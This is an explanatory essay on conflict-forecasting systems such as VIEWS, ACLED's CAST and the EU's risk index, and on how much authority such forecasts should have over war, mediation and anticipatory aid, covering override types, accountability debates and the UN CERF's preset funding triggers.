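# How much authority conflict-forecasting software should have over intervention, and who should control the override

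## How conflict forecasts are made and how they reach a decision

Conflict forecasting uses data and statistical models to estimate where and when armed violence will break out or get worse. A forecast is usually a probability, or an expected number of deaths, for a given place and period. Governments, armed forces, aid agencies and United Nations bodies consult these forecasts when they consider an intervention. An intervention is any outside action to prevent or change a conflict, including mediation, aid, peacekeeping, sanctions and military force. The gravest intervention is a resort to force, which means a state's decision to start using its military, not how it then fights.

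Conflict forecasting is older than machine learning. *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Sweijs and Teer, 2022) describes a burst of work in the 1970s and early 1980s and another after the genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia. It compares eleven systems run by governments, international organisations, charities and research institutes. Most such systems produce a map, a score or a memo that somebody reads, but people can choose whether to let a forecast trigger action before anyone has read it.

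In late 2025 the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University released the 2026 outlook from VIEWS, the forecasting system they run together. PRIO (2025) put the expected number of battle deaths in Sudan at 4,300. That was well below the roughly 7,200 already recorded for 2025, but the estimate had more than doubled in a month, and Håvard Hegre, who leads the VIEWS team, called it a "clear warning bell". ReliefWeb, the UN's information service for aid workers, carried the same forecast. A foreign ministry official who covers Sudan might file the forecast, call the embassy, or ask the minister for money. VIEWS currently triggers no action itself, so if that official is on leave, nothing happens. But a ministry could connect the forecast to a system that automatically sends an alert, drafts an order or makes a payment, even when the official is away.

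The outcome depends heavily on how the ministry wrote the rule. A rule set to trigger at 5,000 expected deaths would not have triggered for Sudan, but one set to trigger when the estimate doubles within a month would have. People have to choose the threshold, which is the value at which an alarm sounds or an action follows.

### From event records to a number

Every forecast begins with a record of past violence. The two main sources are the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) and ACLED, an organisation that logs political violence and protest around the world. Their staff turn news and other reports into rows of data, each with a date, a place, the groups involved and an estimate of deaths. UCDP's yearly categories start at 25 deaths in a calendar year, while ACLED records a battle even if nobody dies, so two systems that use different sources can disagree about a district without either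 being wrong.

The modellers then add predictors. Structural indicators describe slow-moving conditions such as poverty, population and political institutions. *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes 22 inputs, all of this kind. Structural indicators separate risky countries from safe ones fairly well, but they change little from month to month, so they are poor predictors of when conflict will occur. Recent events help predict timing, but only where there has been violence to record. Modellers use news text to try to fill that gap. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) reduces millions of articles to a set of topics and uses the changing mix as a predictor. Christopher Rauh told the University of Cambridge that newspaper text lets the team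 detect changes in low-level risk in countries with no recent history of violence.

The modellers then train the model on many past periods. They pair what was on record at the time with what happened afterwards, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its estimates fit the outcomes. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes the steps for its Conflict Alert System (CAST) in unusual detail. CAST divides time since January 2018 into four-week periods and uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Most provinces have no violence in most periods, so ACLED chose a measure of error (the Tweedie objective) that suits data with many zeros.

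CAST forecasts each province, each country and the world separately, so the results may not add up. For example, the forecasts for a country's provinces might sum to 90 events when the direct forecast for the country is 110. A step called reconciliation then adjusts all the figures as little as possible to make them agree.

ACLED then produces a high and a low scenario. It reruns the model over past periods and records each error, e = y − ŷ, where y is the number of events that occurred and ŷ is the number forecast. For a 95% range, it finds lower and upper cut-offs that contain 95% of those errors and adds each cut-off to the new forecast. If the forecast is 40 events, and 95% of past errors lay between −15 and +30, the range runs from 25 to 70. ACLED makes some further adjustments for difficult cases. The method relies on future errors resembling past ones, which is a reasonable assumption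 in a long, steady war but less so when a ceasefire collapses.

A forecast of 100 expected deaths might mean that about 100 people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths. A mediator and a defence planner would react quite differently to the two. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports that a speaker at a European Commission workshop in March 2025 argued for forecasts that give a spread of outcomes, including the likelihood that deaths will exceed a chosen level. These forecasts are more useful for writing rules, because a rule can then refer to the chance of a disaster instead of an average.

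VIEWS forecasts conflict by country worldwide. For Africa and the Middle East, it also makes forecasts for cells of half a degree on each side, roughly 55 km, which appear on a map as coloured squares (Hegre, Vesco, Colaresi and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*). *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares one such map with events on the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. The forecast closely followed the previous year's violence and spread it over a wider area. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 cells, but only 7 cells passed that mark. The map would have shown roughly where to expect violence, but not which district to evacuate.

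These forecasts do not show what would make violence less likely. In *KI in der Krisenfrüherkennung*, a slide presentation from Germany's Foreign Office, Mangelsdorf (2020) cautioned that the ministry's platform does not use causal models. A high number means that similar conditions have tended to come before violence, but it does not show whether sending aid or troops would lower that number. Any rule that triggers an action directly from a forecast therefore needs another basis for judging whether the action would help.

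### The systems in use

Four of the main systems publish forecasts with a stated horizon, the distance into the future that they cover.

| System | Owner | What it forecasts | Coverage | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | PRIO and Uppsala University | Deaths in conflicts involving a state; chance of passing set levels | Countries worldwide; 55 km cells in Africa and the Middle East | 1 to 36 months, updated monthly |
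| ConflictForecast | Mueller, Rauh and colleagues | Risk of armed conflict, with emphasis on sudden outbreaks in peaceful countries | More than 170 countries; about 65,000 cells | Several horizons, up to about a year, updated monthly |
| CAST | ACLED | Number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians | Provinces, countries, world | Six four-week periods, updated weekly |
| Global Conflict Risk Index | European Commission's Joint Research Centre | Probability of conflict multiplied by its likely intensity | 140 countries | Four years |

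Because the European index multiplies the probability of conflict by its severity, very different risks can get the same score. If severity is measured in plain deaths, a 10% chance of a war that kills 1,000 people scores the same as a 50% chance of one that kills 200. The score is a reasonable way to rank countries for attention, but an automatic response based on it would ignore what the responder most needs to know, which is how likely the war is and how many people it could kill. The EU does not use the index to trigger automatic responses. Officials add country expertise and reporting to it before it feeds into the EU's early warning work.

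Germany's PREVIEW (Prediction, Visualization and Early Warning) produces more than forecasts. In slides from 2020, Mangelsdorf listed charts, maps, dashboards and written analyses among its products, along with machine-learning forecasts, mainly of conflict deaths. A working group drawn from several ministries used the results. According to the slides, readers like maps and want products that are quick and easy to take in. That is useful for a supplier to know, but slightly worrying because such products may leave out error margins.

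SAGE is the UN database where peacekeepers log attacks, troop movements, abductions, protests and rising tensions. People often mention it alongside forecasting systems, but it doesn't make forecasts. In *Predict and prevent*, Duursma and Karlsrud argue that applying machine learning to these records would make "predictive peacekeeping" possible, which they define as combining forecasts of violence with changes in where a mission deploys its staff. SAGE is now part of a larger platform, Unite Aware, which the UN has rolled out in its missions in Cyprus, the Central African Republic and South Sudan. A second phase began in January 2026 to bring it to the remaining missions.

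### Months and minutes

Forecasting conflict differs from warning of an attack already on its way, although both are called "prediction". When a missile is launched, an infrared satellite detects the heat, radar tracks the object, and software calculates from its path where it will land. The uncertainty is about what the object is and whether the sensors are working. Conflict forecasts are about choices that people have not yet made and sometimes do not yet know they will face. The EUISS (2024), the EU's foreign-policy research institute, considers precise warnings of an imminent outbreak of violence rarely possible.

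The time available differs just as much. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and a short-range rocket can take less than a minute, so there is arguably no time for a human decision. A forecast for next quarter leaves time to meet and decide. Slow responses to conflict warnings have causes other than lack of time. Duursma and Karlsrud cite an inspection report in which UN missions took 2.8 days on average to react to attacks on civilians, and better forecasting alone would not have sent out a patrol.

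### How a forecast reaches somebody who can act

Sweijs and Teer describe how a forecast should reach decision-makers in a well-run system. The forecast crosses a threshold that officials set beforehand, and an analyst turns it into a short brief in a fixed format. Somebody with credibility presents the brief to decision-makers, who debate it, perhaps with a menu of possible responses, and decide whether to act. Every system in the table above is a decision-support system, meaning software that gives information or advice to a person who then decides.

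When officials lower the threshold, they get more false alarms (warnings with no violence afterwards) but fewer misses (violence with no warning beforehand). How bad this trade-off is depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens. If 4 of 200 countries enter a new war each year, the base rate is 2%, and even a good model will produce many false alarms about the other 196.

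How governments use conflict forecasts is harder to observe than how the forecasts are designed. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders, names the British, German and Canadian governments as users of VIEWS for internal planning, but adds that PRIO rarely learns how they use it because of political sensitivities. The developers of a leading public system therefore cannot tell whether their forecasts have ever changed a decision by those governments. Evidence from users suggests that the influence is modest. Schvitz and colleagues report that, in a survey of policymakers for the Brussels workshop, most respondents regularly used quantitative data but few had taken up AI tools, because they lacked access, training and confidence in the data. Panellists added that many desk officers lack the skills to read such data, and that a forecast alone leaves them asking who is fighting,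 where, and how many people are affected.

At this last step, officials can trust a forecast too much or too little. An official who has never seen VIEWS make a mistake is at risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong or to stop checking it. One who remembers a single embarrassing false alarm is at risk of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject the output when it is right.

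### A ladder of authority

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation to describe how a person and a computer can share control. They range from a computer that gives no help to one that acts without regard to the human. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that a designer can choose a different level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. This matters for conflict forecasting, where analysis is already highly automated but action hardly is. Decisions about intervention need only five levels.

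1. The system informs. VIEWS publishes its estimate for Sudan, and what the official does with it is the official's business.
2. The system recommends. A predictive peacekeeping tool of the kind Duursma and Karlsrud have in mind could propose a patrol route to a mission commander, who would remain free to send the patrol elsewhere. SAGE on its own stays on the rung below.
3. The system acts after approval. An aid fund's software could prepare a payment for Sudan when the forecast passes a threshold, and hold it until a manager signs. This arrangement is a human in the loop: nothing happens until a person approves.
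4. The system acts unless stopped. In its automatic mode, the American Patriot air-defence system fires at what it classifies as an incoming missile unless an operator intervenes. This is a human on the loop.
5. The system acts alone. Parametric insurance pays out when an agreed index passes an agreed value, and nobody assesses the damage or gives consent first.

Conflict forecasting is closer to automatic decisions than one might expect. PRIO is working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a parametric insurance method for food crises caused by conflict, and on a protocol that would feed VIEWS forecasts into decisions automatically, as far as feasible. When PRIO reported in February 2026, the financing mechanism had not yet launched. It is a form of anticipatory action, which is aid that agencies plan and fund in advance and release on the basis of a forecast, before the harm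 occurs. A trigger is the rule that ties a threshold to a specific action or release of money.

An insurance payment that software makes alone may do less harm than an air strike approved by three people, so a high rung does not mean high stakes. People still made the decision behind the payment, perhaps a year earlier, when they wrote the trigger, chose the index and agreed on the value. They knew less about the case then, but were also under less pressure.

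### Kinds of override

An override is the power to refuse, stop or reverse what a system recommends or does, or to change its thresholds. These powers differ in when a person can use them and in what happens if nobody uses them.

On the third rung, the money can't move without the manager's consent, so it stays where it is if the manager refuses, is ill or forgets to sign. On the fourth rung, the action goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it within a time limit. The two powers look alike on an organisation chart, but they produce opposite results in a badly staffed office, because a manager's absence blocks the action on the third rung and in effect approves it on the fourth.

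Whether an action can be stopped or reversed once it has begun depends on the action. An agency can freeze the second instalment of a grant or turn a convoy around, but it cannot recover cash that families have already spent on food. Nor can a government undo the bombing of an airfield.

Changing a threshold affects all future cases. It is less visible than a veto but probably more powerful, and people can have the same effect without meaning to. If a trigger fires at 500 expected deaths and the developers retrain the model so that its estimates run a fifth higher, the trigger will fire more often even though nobody has changed the rule. This is plausible because ACLED built CAST to allow weekly retuning, and PRIO reports that VIEWS has moved its forecasts to an entirely new production pipeline. Whoever controls the model therefore controls part of the override, whether or not a contract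 mentions it.

Switching the system off is the least selective power, because it ends both the false alarms and the useful warnings. It also stops any aid that depends on a trigger, unless someone has arranged another way to release it.

Officials can also override a low forecast and act if they believe a war is coming. If a rule lets people block an automatic payment but not order one without an alarm, they can't correct the system when it misses a war. Because the modeller, the person who set the threshold and the manager who let the deadline pass all contribute to the outcome, a system's output can lead to harm for which nobody can fairly or effectively be held accountable. Lawyers and philosophers call this an accountability gap.

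## The case for forecasts that advise and never decide

One way to keep people answerable for an intervention is to limit forecasting systems to the two lowest levels of authority, informing and recommending, and leave everything else to a person. Some supporters of this view expect forecasts to be very good and fear that officials will stop thinking for themselves as a result. Others go further and argue that even advice from these systems does harm in decisions about war.

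### Acting on a number nobody can explain

In the United Nations University article *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* (2026), the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that in conflict prevention "prediction is never neutral". A warning can change diplomatic decisions, shift resources, stigmatize a nation or give others grounds to intervene.

Suppose a forecast puts the risk of civil war in a small country at 40%, up from 10% a month earlier. Donors may move money there from a neighbouring country, embassies may send families home, and lenders may charge the government more to borrow. A foreign government that already wanted to send troops can now quote the figure in support. If the rise came from a burst of near-identical news articles about a disputed election, the country has suffered these effects without any real increase in risk, and it has no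 obvious way to appeal.

Marwala's second article, *From Black Box to Watchtower* (2026), turns to the officials who receive the forecast. It grants that neural networks and other hard-to-interpret models have forecast conflict with impressive accuracy, but argues that nobody can question, audit or take ownership of a bare score. Marwala writes that policymakers who act on outputs they do not understand "are not exercising judgment; they are outsourcing it", and calls the habit "algorithmic superstition". In the example above, an official who sees only "40%" can only accept or ignore it, while one who knows that the rise came from election coverage can call the embassy and ask whether anything has happened in the streets.

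A long track record can stand in for an explanation of how a model works. Few ministers could explain a weather model, but they should still heed a hurricane warning, because forecasters can check their models against many past storms. New wars are rare, so a conflict model has a much thinner record. Being marked as dangerous can also harm a country's reputation, and its government can reasonably ask for the reason.

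Marwala would let governments keep using these tools, but he asks that officials learn which variables drive a forecast and where it is uncertain, that institutions record who built the model and on what data and assumptions, and that somebody keep checking whether a model that worked in one region or decade still works in another. He also favours interpretable models. Officials could meet most of these demands before a crisis. His argument therefore rules out blind deference but may still allow a payment rule that officials understood and tested in advance.

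Keeping forecasts advisory also does not remove the first harm he raises, because a published warning can stigmatize a country even if no government acts on it.

### How a forecast can make war look more permissible

International law forbids states to use force against each other, with narrow exceptions, mainly self-defence against an armed attack and force authorised by the UN Security Council. The just war tradition, a much older body of moral thought, adds further tests. A war must have a just cause, be a last resort, do less harm than it prevents, and have a reasonable prospect of success. Almost all of these tests require leaders to make predictions, so forecasting software is an attractive aid.

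In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), Toni Erskine, a professor at the Australian National University, describes two ways such software could weaken restraint: "misplaced responsibility" and "predicted permissibility".

Misplaced responsibility is the comforting but false belief that a tool can take over a leader's responsibility. A prime minister who orders a strike on a neighbour's missile base knows she will have to answer for the deaths, which gives her a reason to demand strong evidence. If she feels that the system shares that responsibility, she may settle for weaker evidence. The strike then seems easier to justify because she has lowered her own standard, even though the threat and the law have not changed. Erskine argues that advice from software neither transfers nor dilutes responsibility, which stays with political and military leaders and with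 the executive and legislature. She wants governments to say so explicitly and to train leaders to treat outputs as "data-driven guesses".

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, raises a more cynical concern. Its author, Filler, treats much of the ethical anxiety about military AI as misplaced and worries more that commanders will use the systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility. Training might cure the illusion that Erskine describes, but it would do little about a commander who understands the software and wants to shift the blame.

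Predicted permissibility arises when software gives a single answer, with unwarranted certainty, to a complex and open question. Suppose intelligence staff disagree about whether a neighbour's troop build-up is an exercise, a bluff or the start of an invasion, and the system reports an 80% chance of attack. The staff's disagreement was a reason to wait, but the single figure makes that disagreement easy to forget. The figure also appears to settle whether the government may strike first in self-defence, although lawyers dispute whether a state may ever do so and how imminent the attack would have to be.

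The problem gets worse when a decision depends on several predictions. Suppose the system gives an 80% chance that an attack is coming, 80% that diplomacy will fail, 80% that a first strike will work and 80% that the strike will save more lives than it costs. Each figure seems to favor a strike, but if the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. They probably aren't independent, in which case the chance could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. A cabinet that considers the forecasts one at a time could approve a war even when at least one of the four conditions will probably not hold.

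Erskine and Steven Miller (2026) concede in *Computer says, “war”* that their concern about software in these decisions remains speculative. They cite early signs, including reports that contractors working with US special forces tested a system for predicting attacks, but no example of a government that went to war on a machine's advice.

Leaders also make these mistakes without software. Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq concluded that war had not been a last resort, and that ministers had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. The risks Erskine describes are best understood as old failings that software may worsen. The newer difficulty may be accounting for the decision afterwards. The Iraq inquiry could read minutes and question ministers, but Erskine and Miller fear that a state that relied on an opaque model might be unable to explain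 its decision to go to war, or even fully understand it.

### What the Australian project recommended

Erskine's two risks come from a research project that she led from 2022 to 2025 with money from Australia's Department of Defence. Twenty-two researchers in politics, law, computer science and other fields held two workshops and discussed their early recommendations with senior Australian officials. The project's August 2025 policy report contains nineteen short briefs. Each gives only its own authors' views, so no one recommendation represents the project as a whole.

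The report groups its concerns under four "complications". Machines may displace human judgment and cause unintended escalation. People may defer to machines and let their own expertise decay. Opaque algorithms may undermine the legitimacy of a decision to go to war. AI may also change the organisations that use it, including their chains of command.

Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, recommends prohibiting the automation of resort-to-force decisions. She argues that because AI increases the volume of information, the speed of action and the scale of the effects, someone who knows the subject must interpret the information and think through the possible outcomes. Full automation removes that person, and a technician who understands only the software cannot replace them, so Davis wants senior military and intelligence experts at the centre of the decision.

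Davis's ban clearly covers a system that starts a war on its own or will start one unless somebody stops it. It is less clear how the ban applies to a system that drafts a strike order and waits for a president's signature. The president has formally made the decision, but whether she has made it in the sense Davis cares about depends on what she does between receiving the draft and signing it.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, is less strict than Davis. In her brief, she advises governments not to replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine error. A system that proved better than any general at recognising a real attack would still fall under Davis's ban. It would meet Deeks's condition on accuracy, though she also wants leaders to give clear instructions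 on when, if ever, the law allows them to delegate the use of force.

Other briefs suggest that advice also needs limits. Benjamin Zala of Monash University, writing about nuclear weapons, would restrict what governments use AI-assisted warnings for, giving priority to jobs such as working out how to evade an attack or checking that states are keeping to arms-control agreements. Erskine and Davis warn that a state which relies on such software at many points may lose its capacity to learn from its mistakes. For example, a ministry might cut the time for checking a forecast from three days to three hours because the last ten forecasts were fine, and after a few years its staff might not remember how to do the longer check. Models also learn from past events, so they can bias plans towards whatever the state did before, even if a person makes every final decision.

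Governments have already promised that machines will not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller list American policy statements since 2022, an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, and a document that 61 states supported at a summit in Seoul that year. They find far less about other decisions to go to war, because negotiators have concentrated on weapons and rarely discussed software that helps a government decide whether to fight. They also doubt that the nuclear promises are enough, because a leader can remain in the loop but merely endorse an output that she cannot understand or audit.

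### The stricter view

Everyone discussed so far would let a forecast inform the decision to intervene. Neil Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that merely consulting one is likely to damage that decision. Renic, who teaches military ethics at the University of New South Wales, deliberately picks the two moral tests that seem best suited to software because both depend on a probability. The first is whether force has a reasonable prospect of success. The second applies to limited force, such as a single missile strike or a temporary no-fly zone, which leaders should avoid under this test when it is likely to grow into a war.

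His main argument about success is that it has no common scale. Ukraine could succeed by retaking Crimea, by recovering the land that Russia has seized since 2022, or simply by surviving as an independent state. A model that estimates the chance of success has to learn from past wars, which somebody must first label as successes or failures. In an invented example of 100 past interventions, perhaps 70 succeeded if success means defeating the other army, but only 25 if it means a stable government five years later. A model would start from 70% or 25% depending on the definition, even though the wars and the data are the same. No amount of extra data would show which definition is right, because the choice is moral and political.

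Renic adds that much of what wins wars is hard to measure. One public ranking compares 145 armed forces by size, equipment, money and geography, but morale, will and luck can't be tabulated this way. In Vietnam, American leaders relied on statistics that were often inaccurate or irrelevant, made the enemy body count their goal, and underestimated how long the other side would keep fighting.

The objection about scale applies to estimates of whether sending an army would work, but largely not to forecasts of battle deaths, since a death in Sudan and a death in Ukraine count the same.

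### Libya in 2011

In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's government was trying to crush an uprising. NATO took over the air campaign, and in October rebels captured and killed Gaddafi. Renic writes that the military outcome was never in doubt, and that a good enough decision-support system would surely have confirmed that victory would be swift and complete. Libya then disintegrated politically, and slave markets appeared on its coast.

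Suppose a cabinet had asked such a system in March 2011 whether NATO would defeat Gaddafi's forces. An answer of 98% would have been about right. If the cabinet had asked whether Libya would have a single working government in 2016, the system would have had only a few comparable cases to learn from, such as Iraq after 2003, and a reasonable range might have been 10% to 60%. The cabinet could also have asked whether fewer civilians would die if NATO intervened than if it stayed away. That answer depends on what would have happened in Libya without the air campaign, which nobody can observe.

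Even if all three forecasts were as good as the evidence allows, the cabinet would still have to choose which of them measured success. Renic thinks the proper standard is a just peace. He fears that leaders given a figure like the 98% will treat the matter as solved and never reach the harder questions, in which case the forecast would do harm because it was correct.

Libya only partly supports this argument. The leaders who gave too little thought to the aftermath were not using AI, so the example shows that a narrow idea of success is dangerous, but not that software makes leaders' ideas narrower. A forecast of violence over the following three years might even have helped by prompting somebody to ask who would govern after Gaddafi, though current models would not have shown how NATO's own bombing changed the risk.

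Renic's concern about escalation is partly about how the software displays options. People have a bias towards action; goalkeepers, for example, tend to dive at penalties when they might do better to stand still. If a display listed five possible strikes, each with a percentage risk of escalation, but gave no figure for doing nothing, a 12% risk next to the mildest strike would look like an invitation to order it. Renic's evidence comes from a press report on Israel's selection of targets in Gaza, where staff often spent about 20 seconds on each machine recommendation. He admits that this is not a perfect parallel for a cabinet's decision about war, and a cabinet would normally have far more time.

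Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, disagrees with Renic about whether a general should ask the software what is likely to happen next. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use AI, including large language models, to understand how a conflict might escalate.

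Renic's argument is severe, but he does not propose a ban on advice. He expects arms races and the profit motive to bring AI into these decisions anyway. He asks governments to leave enough time in the process for people to deliberate, and to identify the points at which people lose the ability, or even the inclination, to overrule the system.

### People predict wars badly too

Renic himself calls the human record "dismal". Leaders have long overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the losses, and they have gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration. Experts have also underestimated a country's chances. In February 2022, Russian and Western analysts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. If Ukraine's leaders had used those forecasts to apply the test of reasonable success, they might have surrendered.

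This is a serious problem for Renic. If unaided judgment is this poor, he has to show that advice would make it worse, not just that the advice would be imperfect. He replies that a system's errors may be as severe as human ones but harder to find and correct. That is plausible for an opaque model, but less so for one whose forecasts anyone can compare with events every month, as with the public conflict-forecasting systems. But the Ukrainian case also shows how dangerous it would have been to let any forecast decide, including one that most experts shared.

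People's poor record at prediction does much less to weaken Marwala and Erskine's argument, since they already accept that leaders may consult forecasts. Letting the system decide because people predict badly assumes that a decision to go to war is only as good as the prediction behind it. Erica Harper (2024), in *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded*, objects to this framing. She writes that machines may be unable to reproduce every dimension of human decision-making, and that people may not want them to. Better accuracy would also not fix misplaced responsibility, and might make it worse, since a leader will probably find it easier to hide behind a system that is usually right.

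Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who wrote one of the Australian project's briefs, are more hopeful about advice. They want leaders to have "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that an adversary is acting out of fear, and seeing that their own actions may have caused that fear. They think AI could help by finding patterns in historical and current data that analysts miss. They explore the idea through thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed some Soviet officials. A useful tool in 1983 might have shown NATO commanders that Soviet alerts were rising in step with the exercise, which would suggest fear more than a plan to attack.

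A tool like that would give leaders a second explanation, so it would work against the false certainty that worries Erskine. But the same alerts would fit a Soviet plan to strike first, and a differently built tool might have ranked that explanation highest. Thought experiments cannot show which kind of tool governments would buy. Wheeler and Holmes themselves warn that too much reliance on AI could depersonalise diplomacy, which depends on trust that people often build face to face. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a summary of their research for journalists, adds that AI cannot experience fear or trust. Wheeler and Holmes present AI as a complement to human judgment, so their case answers Renic without supporting automatic decisions.

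Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, also defends using AI to support decisions without delegating them to it. She discusses "non-autonomous" AI, which helps a person with part of a task and leaves the rest to them. According to Erskine and Miller's summary of her research, such systems could help commanders narrow and rank the possible courses of action, picture a complex situation, and cope with stress and fatigue. This help would also be valuable to an exhausted cabinet.

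Despite the benefits she lists, Vold thinks non-autonomous systems need regulation too, because they can influence their users, weaken their skills and undermine their sense of responsibility. A tool can become so much a part of how someone thinks that an update or breakdown affects their own abilities. Narrowing the options is also a form of power. If software cuts twelve options to three and drops mediation, the president may choose freely among the three without ever considering the option that would have avoided a war. Human aides also narrow the options, but a president can ask them what they left out and why.

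### Force, mediation and aid

Predicted permissibility is a problem only for force, because force is generally banned, with exceptions. A government has to show that it is acting in self-defence before it bombs a neighbour, but it doesn't need that justification to offer a mediator or to send food with the host country's consent. Davis's ban also covers only the resort to force, so it wouldn't affect an aid fund. Renic's argument about escalation applies mostly to force too, though sanctions and peacekeepers can also provoke a reaction.

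His argument about success partly applies here. An aid agency can count the households that received cash before the fighting reached them, but a mediator's success is harder to measure. If a ceasefire holds for a year because it leaves a warlord in charge of a province, people will disagree about whether the mediation worked, and a model trained to predict "successful" mediation would reflect the judgment of whoever labeled its training cases.

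Responsibility can be misplaced wherever software gives advice. A fund manager can blame the model for sending money to the wrong province, much as a general can blame it for a strike. Marwala's argument applies most widely because he explicitly includes diplomacy and the movement of resources.

Waiting for a person to decide also has different consequences for war than for aid. If leaders hesitate over starting a war, they usually don't start one, which is what the law requires in most cases. There are terrible exceptions, such as Rwanda in 1994, where outside governments hesitated while the killing went on. With aid, delay usually does harm. If a manager takes three weeks to approve a payment, families may have to flee without money or food even though the forecast was right. If the manager pays at once and the violence never comes, the agency has spent money it could have used elsewhere,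 but poor families have still received cash.

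## The case for letting a forecast release aid by a preset rule

Aid agencies often get a warning months before a crisis but still start work only after people have begun to flee. Supporters of preset rules want agencies to avoid this delay by agreeing in advance on the forecast value that releases the money. Such a rule falls somewhere between acting after approval and acting alone on the ladder of authority, depending on how much checking the agency still does once the forecast reaches that value.

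### Warnings that nobody acted on

Forecasters began warning of a severe drought in the Horn of Africa in August 2010. Most of the aid for Somalia arrived only after the UN declared a famine there in July 2011, and about 260,000 people died.

In August 2017 the Myanmar army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh. In *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, Kjærum and Madsen quote two evaluations of how ready the UN was. UNICEF's two-year strategy, written that March, had no plan for new arrivals, although the evaluators thought the history of the Rohingya made more arrivals predictable. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had little emergency stock and a small team looking after 34,000 registered refugees. It had to import supplies and specialists after people had begun to cross.

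The Rohingya case is a slight problem for the argument for preset rules. UNHCR had a tool that ranked emergencies as low, medium or high risk, and three weeks before the exodus it ranked Bangladesh as medium. A rule that released money only at "high" would have released nothing. Human planners often make the same kind of mistake. Kjærum and Madsen, who work for the Danish Refugee Council, looked at 140 humanitarian response plans and found that about 70% had underestimated how many people would be displaced.

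Even a good warning can fail to produce a response. Monnier, Benett and colleagues write in *Warning Without Response* that donors and ministers want more certainty before they spend money, and that ongoing wars take up their attention. Mandates are vague, agencies work separately, and few have agreed on what level of risk should prompt a response. Sometimes nobody has staff or supplies nearby, or the alert doesn't explain why violence is rising. People also tend not to accept that a threat is real until it disrupts something they already run, and by then it is too late to prevent the violence.

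Monnier and colleagues ask for clear thresholds for action, shared procedures and flexible multi-year funding rather than more accurate forecasts. Greater accuracy might satisfy a donor who wants certainty, but it would not ensure that a warehouse is in the right district. Most of what they propose would work just as well if a person still approved every payment.

### Deciding before the crisis

The argument for a preset rule is that it commits a fund to decisions made before a crisis. Suppose a fund manager agrees in March that if the forecast for any of six provinces crosses a set threshold, $2 million will go to cash grants and clean water there. In September, the forecast for one province crosses it. Without the rule, she would now have to judge whether the forecast was good enough, find money that Sudan also needs, decide which agency does what, and explain to the host government why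 she had singled out that province. Because of the rule, she settled all of this in March, when no crisis was pressing, along with how many false alarms to accept. Nobody knew then which province would cross the threshold first, so nobody had much reason to bargain for a favourite.

Such a rule moves some of the bargaining to the drafting stage, where a government may press for a threshold that its own districts will easily pass. It also ties up money that could go to other crises. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) pays for much of the world's anticipatory action, and CERF (2025) contrasts committing money in advance with the fund's usual grants, which are "reactive and largely discretionary". Money promised for a possible flood in Chad has to stay available, even if another crisis that week is worse, and CERF expected an income of only about $410 million in 2025, its lowest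 in a decade.

### How the UN fund releases money

The senior UN official in a country first asks the Emergency Relief Coordinator, the head of UN humanitarian work, for permission to develop a plan. If the Coordinator agrees, the country official draws up the plan with the government, aid agencies and OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. The plan, which CERF calls a framework, has four parts: a trigger, a list of planned activities, reserved money, and a method for learning from what happens. The Coordinator then endorses it, usually for two years. When the trigger is reached, an automated allocation process begins, and CERF pays agencies for projects it has already approved.

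The thresholds are specific. In Fiji, the regional weather centre has to forecast that a cyclone will reach Category 4 or 5 within 250 km of the country. In Bangladesh, one of the two tests is a forecast that the river at Bahadurabad will rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level and keep rising. The forecast met that test on 4 July 2024, and 16 minutes later CERF allocated $6.2 million for cash, animal feed and other help for 388,000 people. That may be enough time to check a reading, but not to reconsider whether Bangladesh should get the money.

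Hurricane Melissa offers something close to a natural comparison. CERF released $4 million for Haiti on 21 October 2025 and another $4 million for Cuba on 24 October, five days before the storm reached Cuba. The main difference in Jamaica was that it had no CERF framework, so no one had agreed beforehand to spend money on the basis of a forecast. UN analysts warned on 23 October, five days before the storm struck Jamaica, that it would be historic for the country, but CERF's $4 million grant came in response to the damage. According to CERF, the warning still brought that grant forward by several days.

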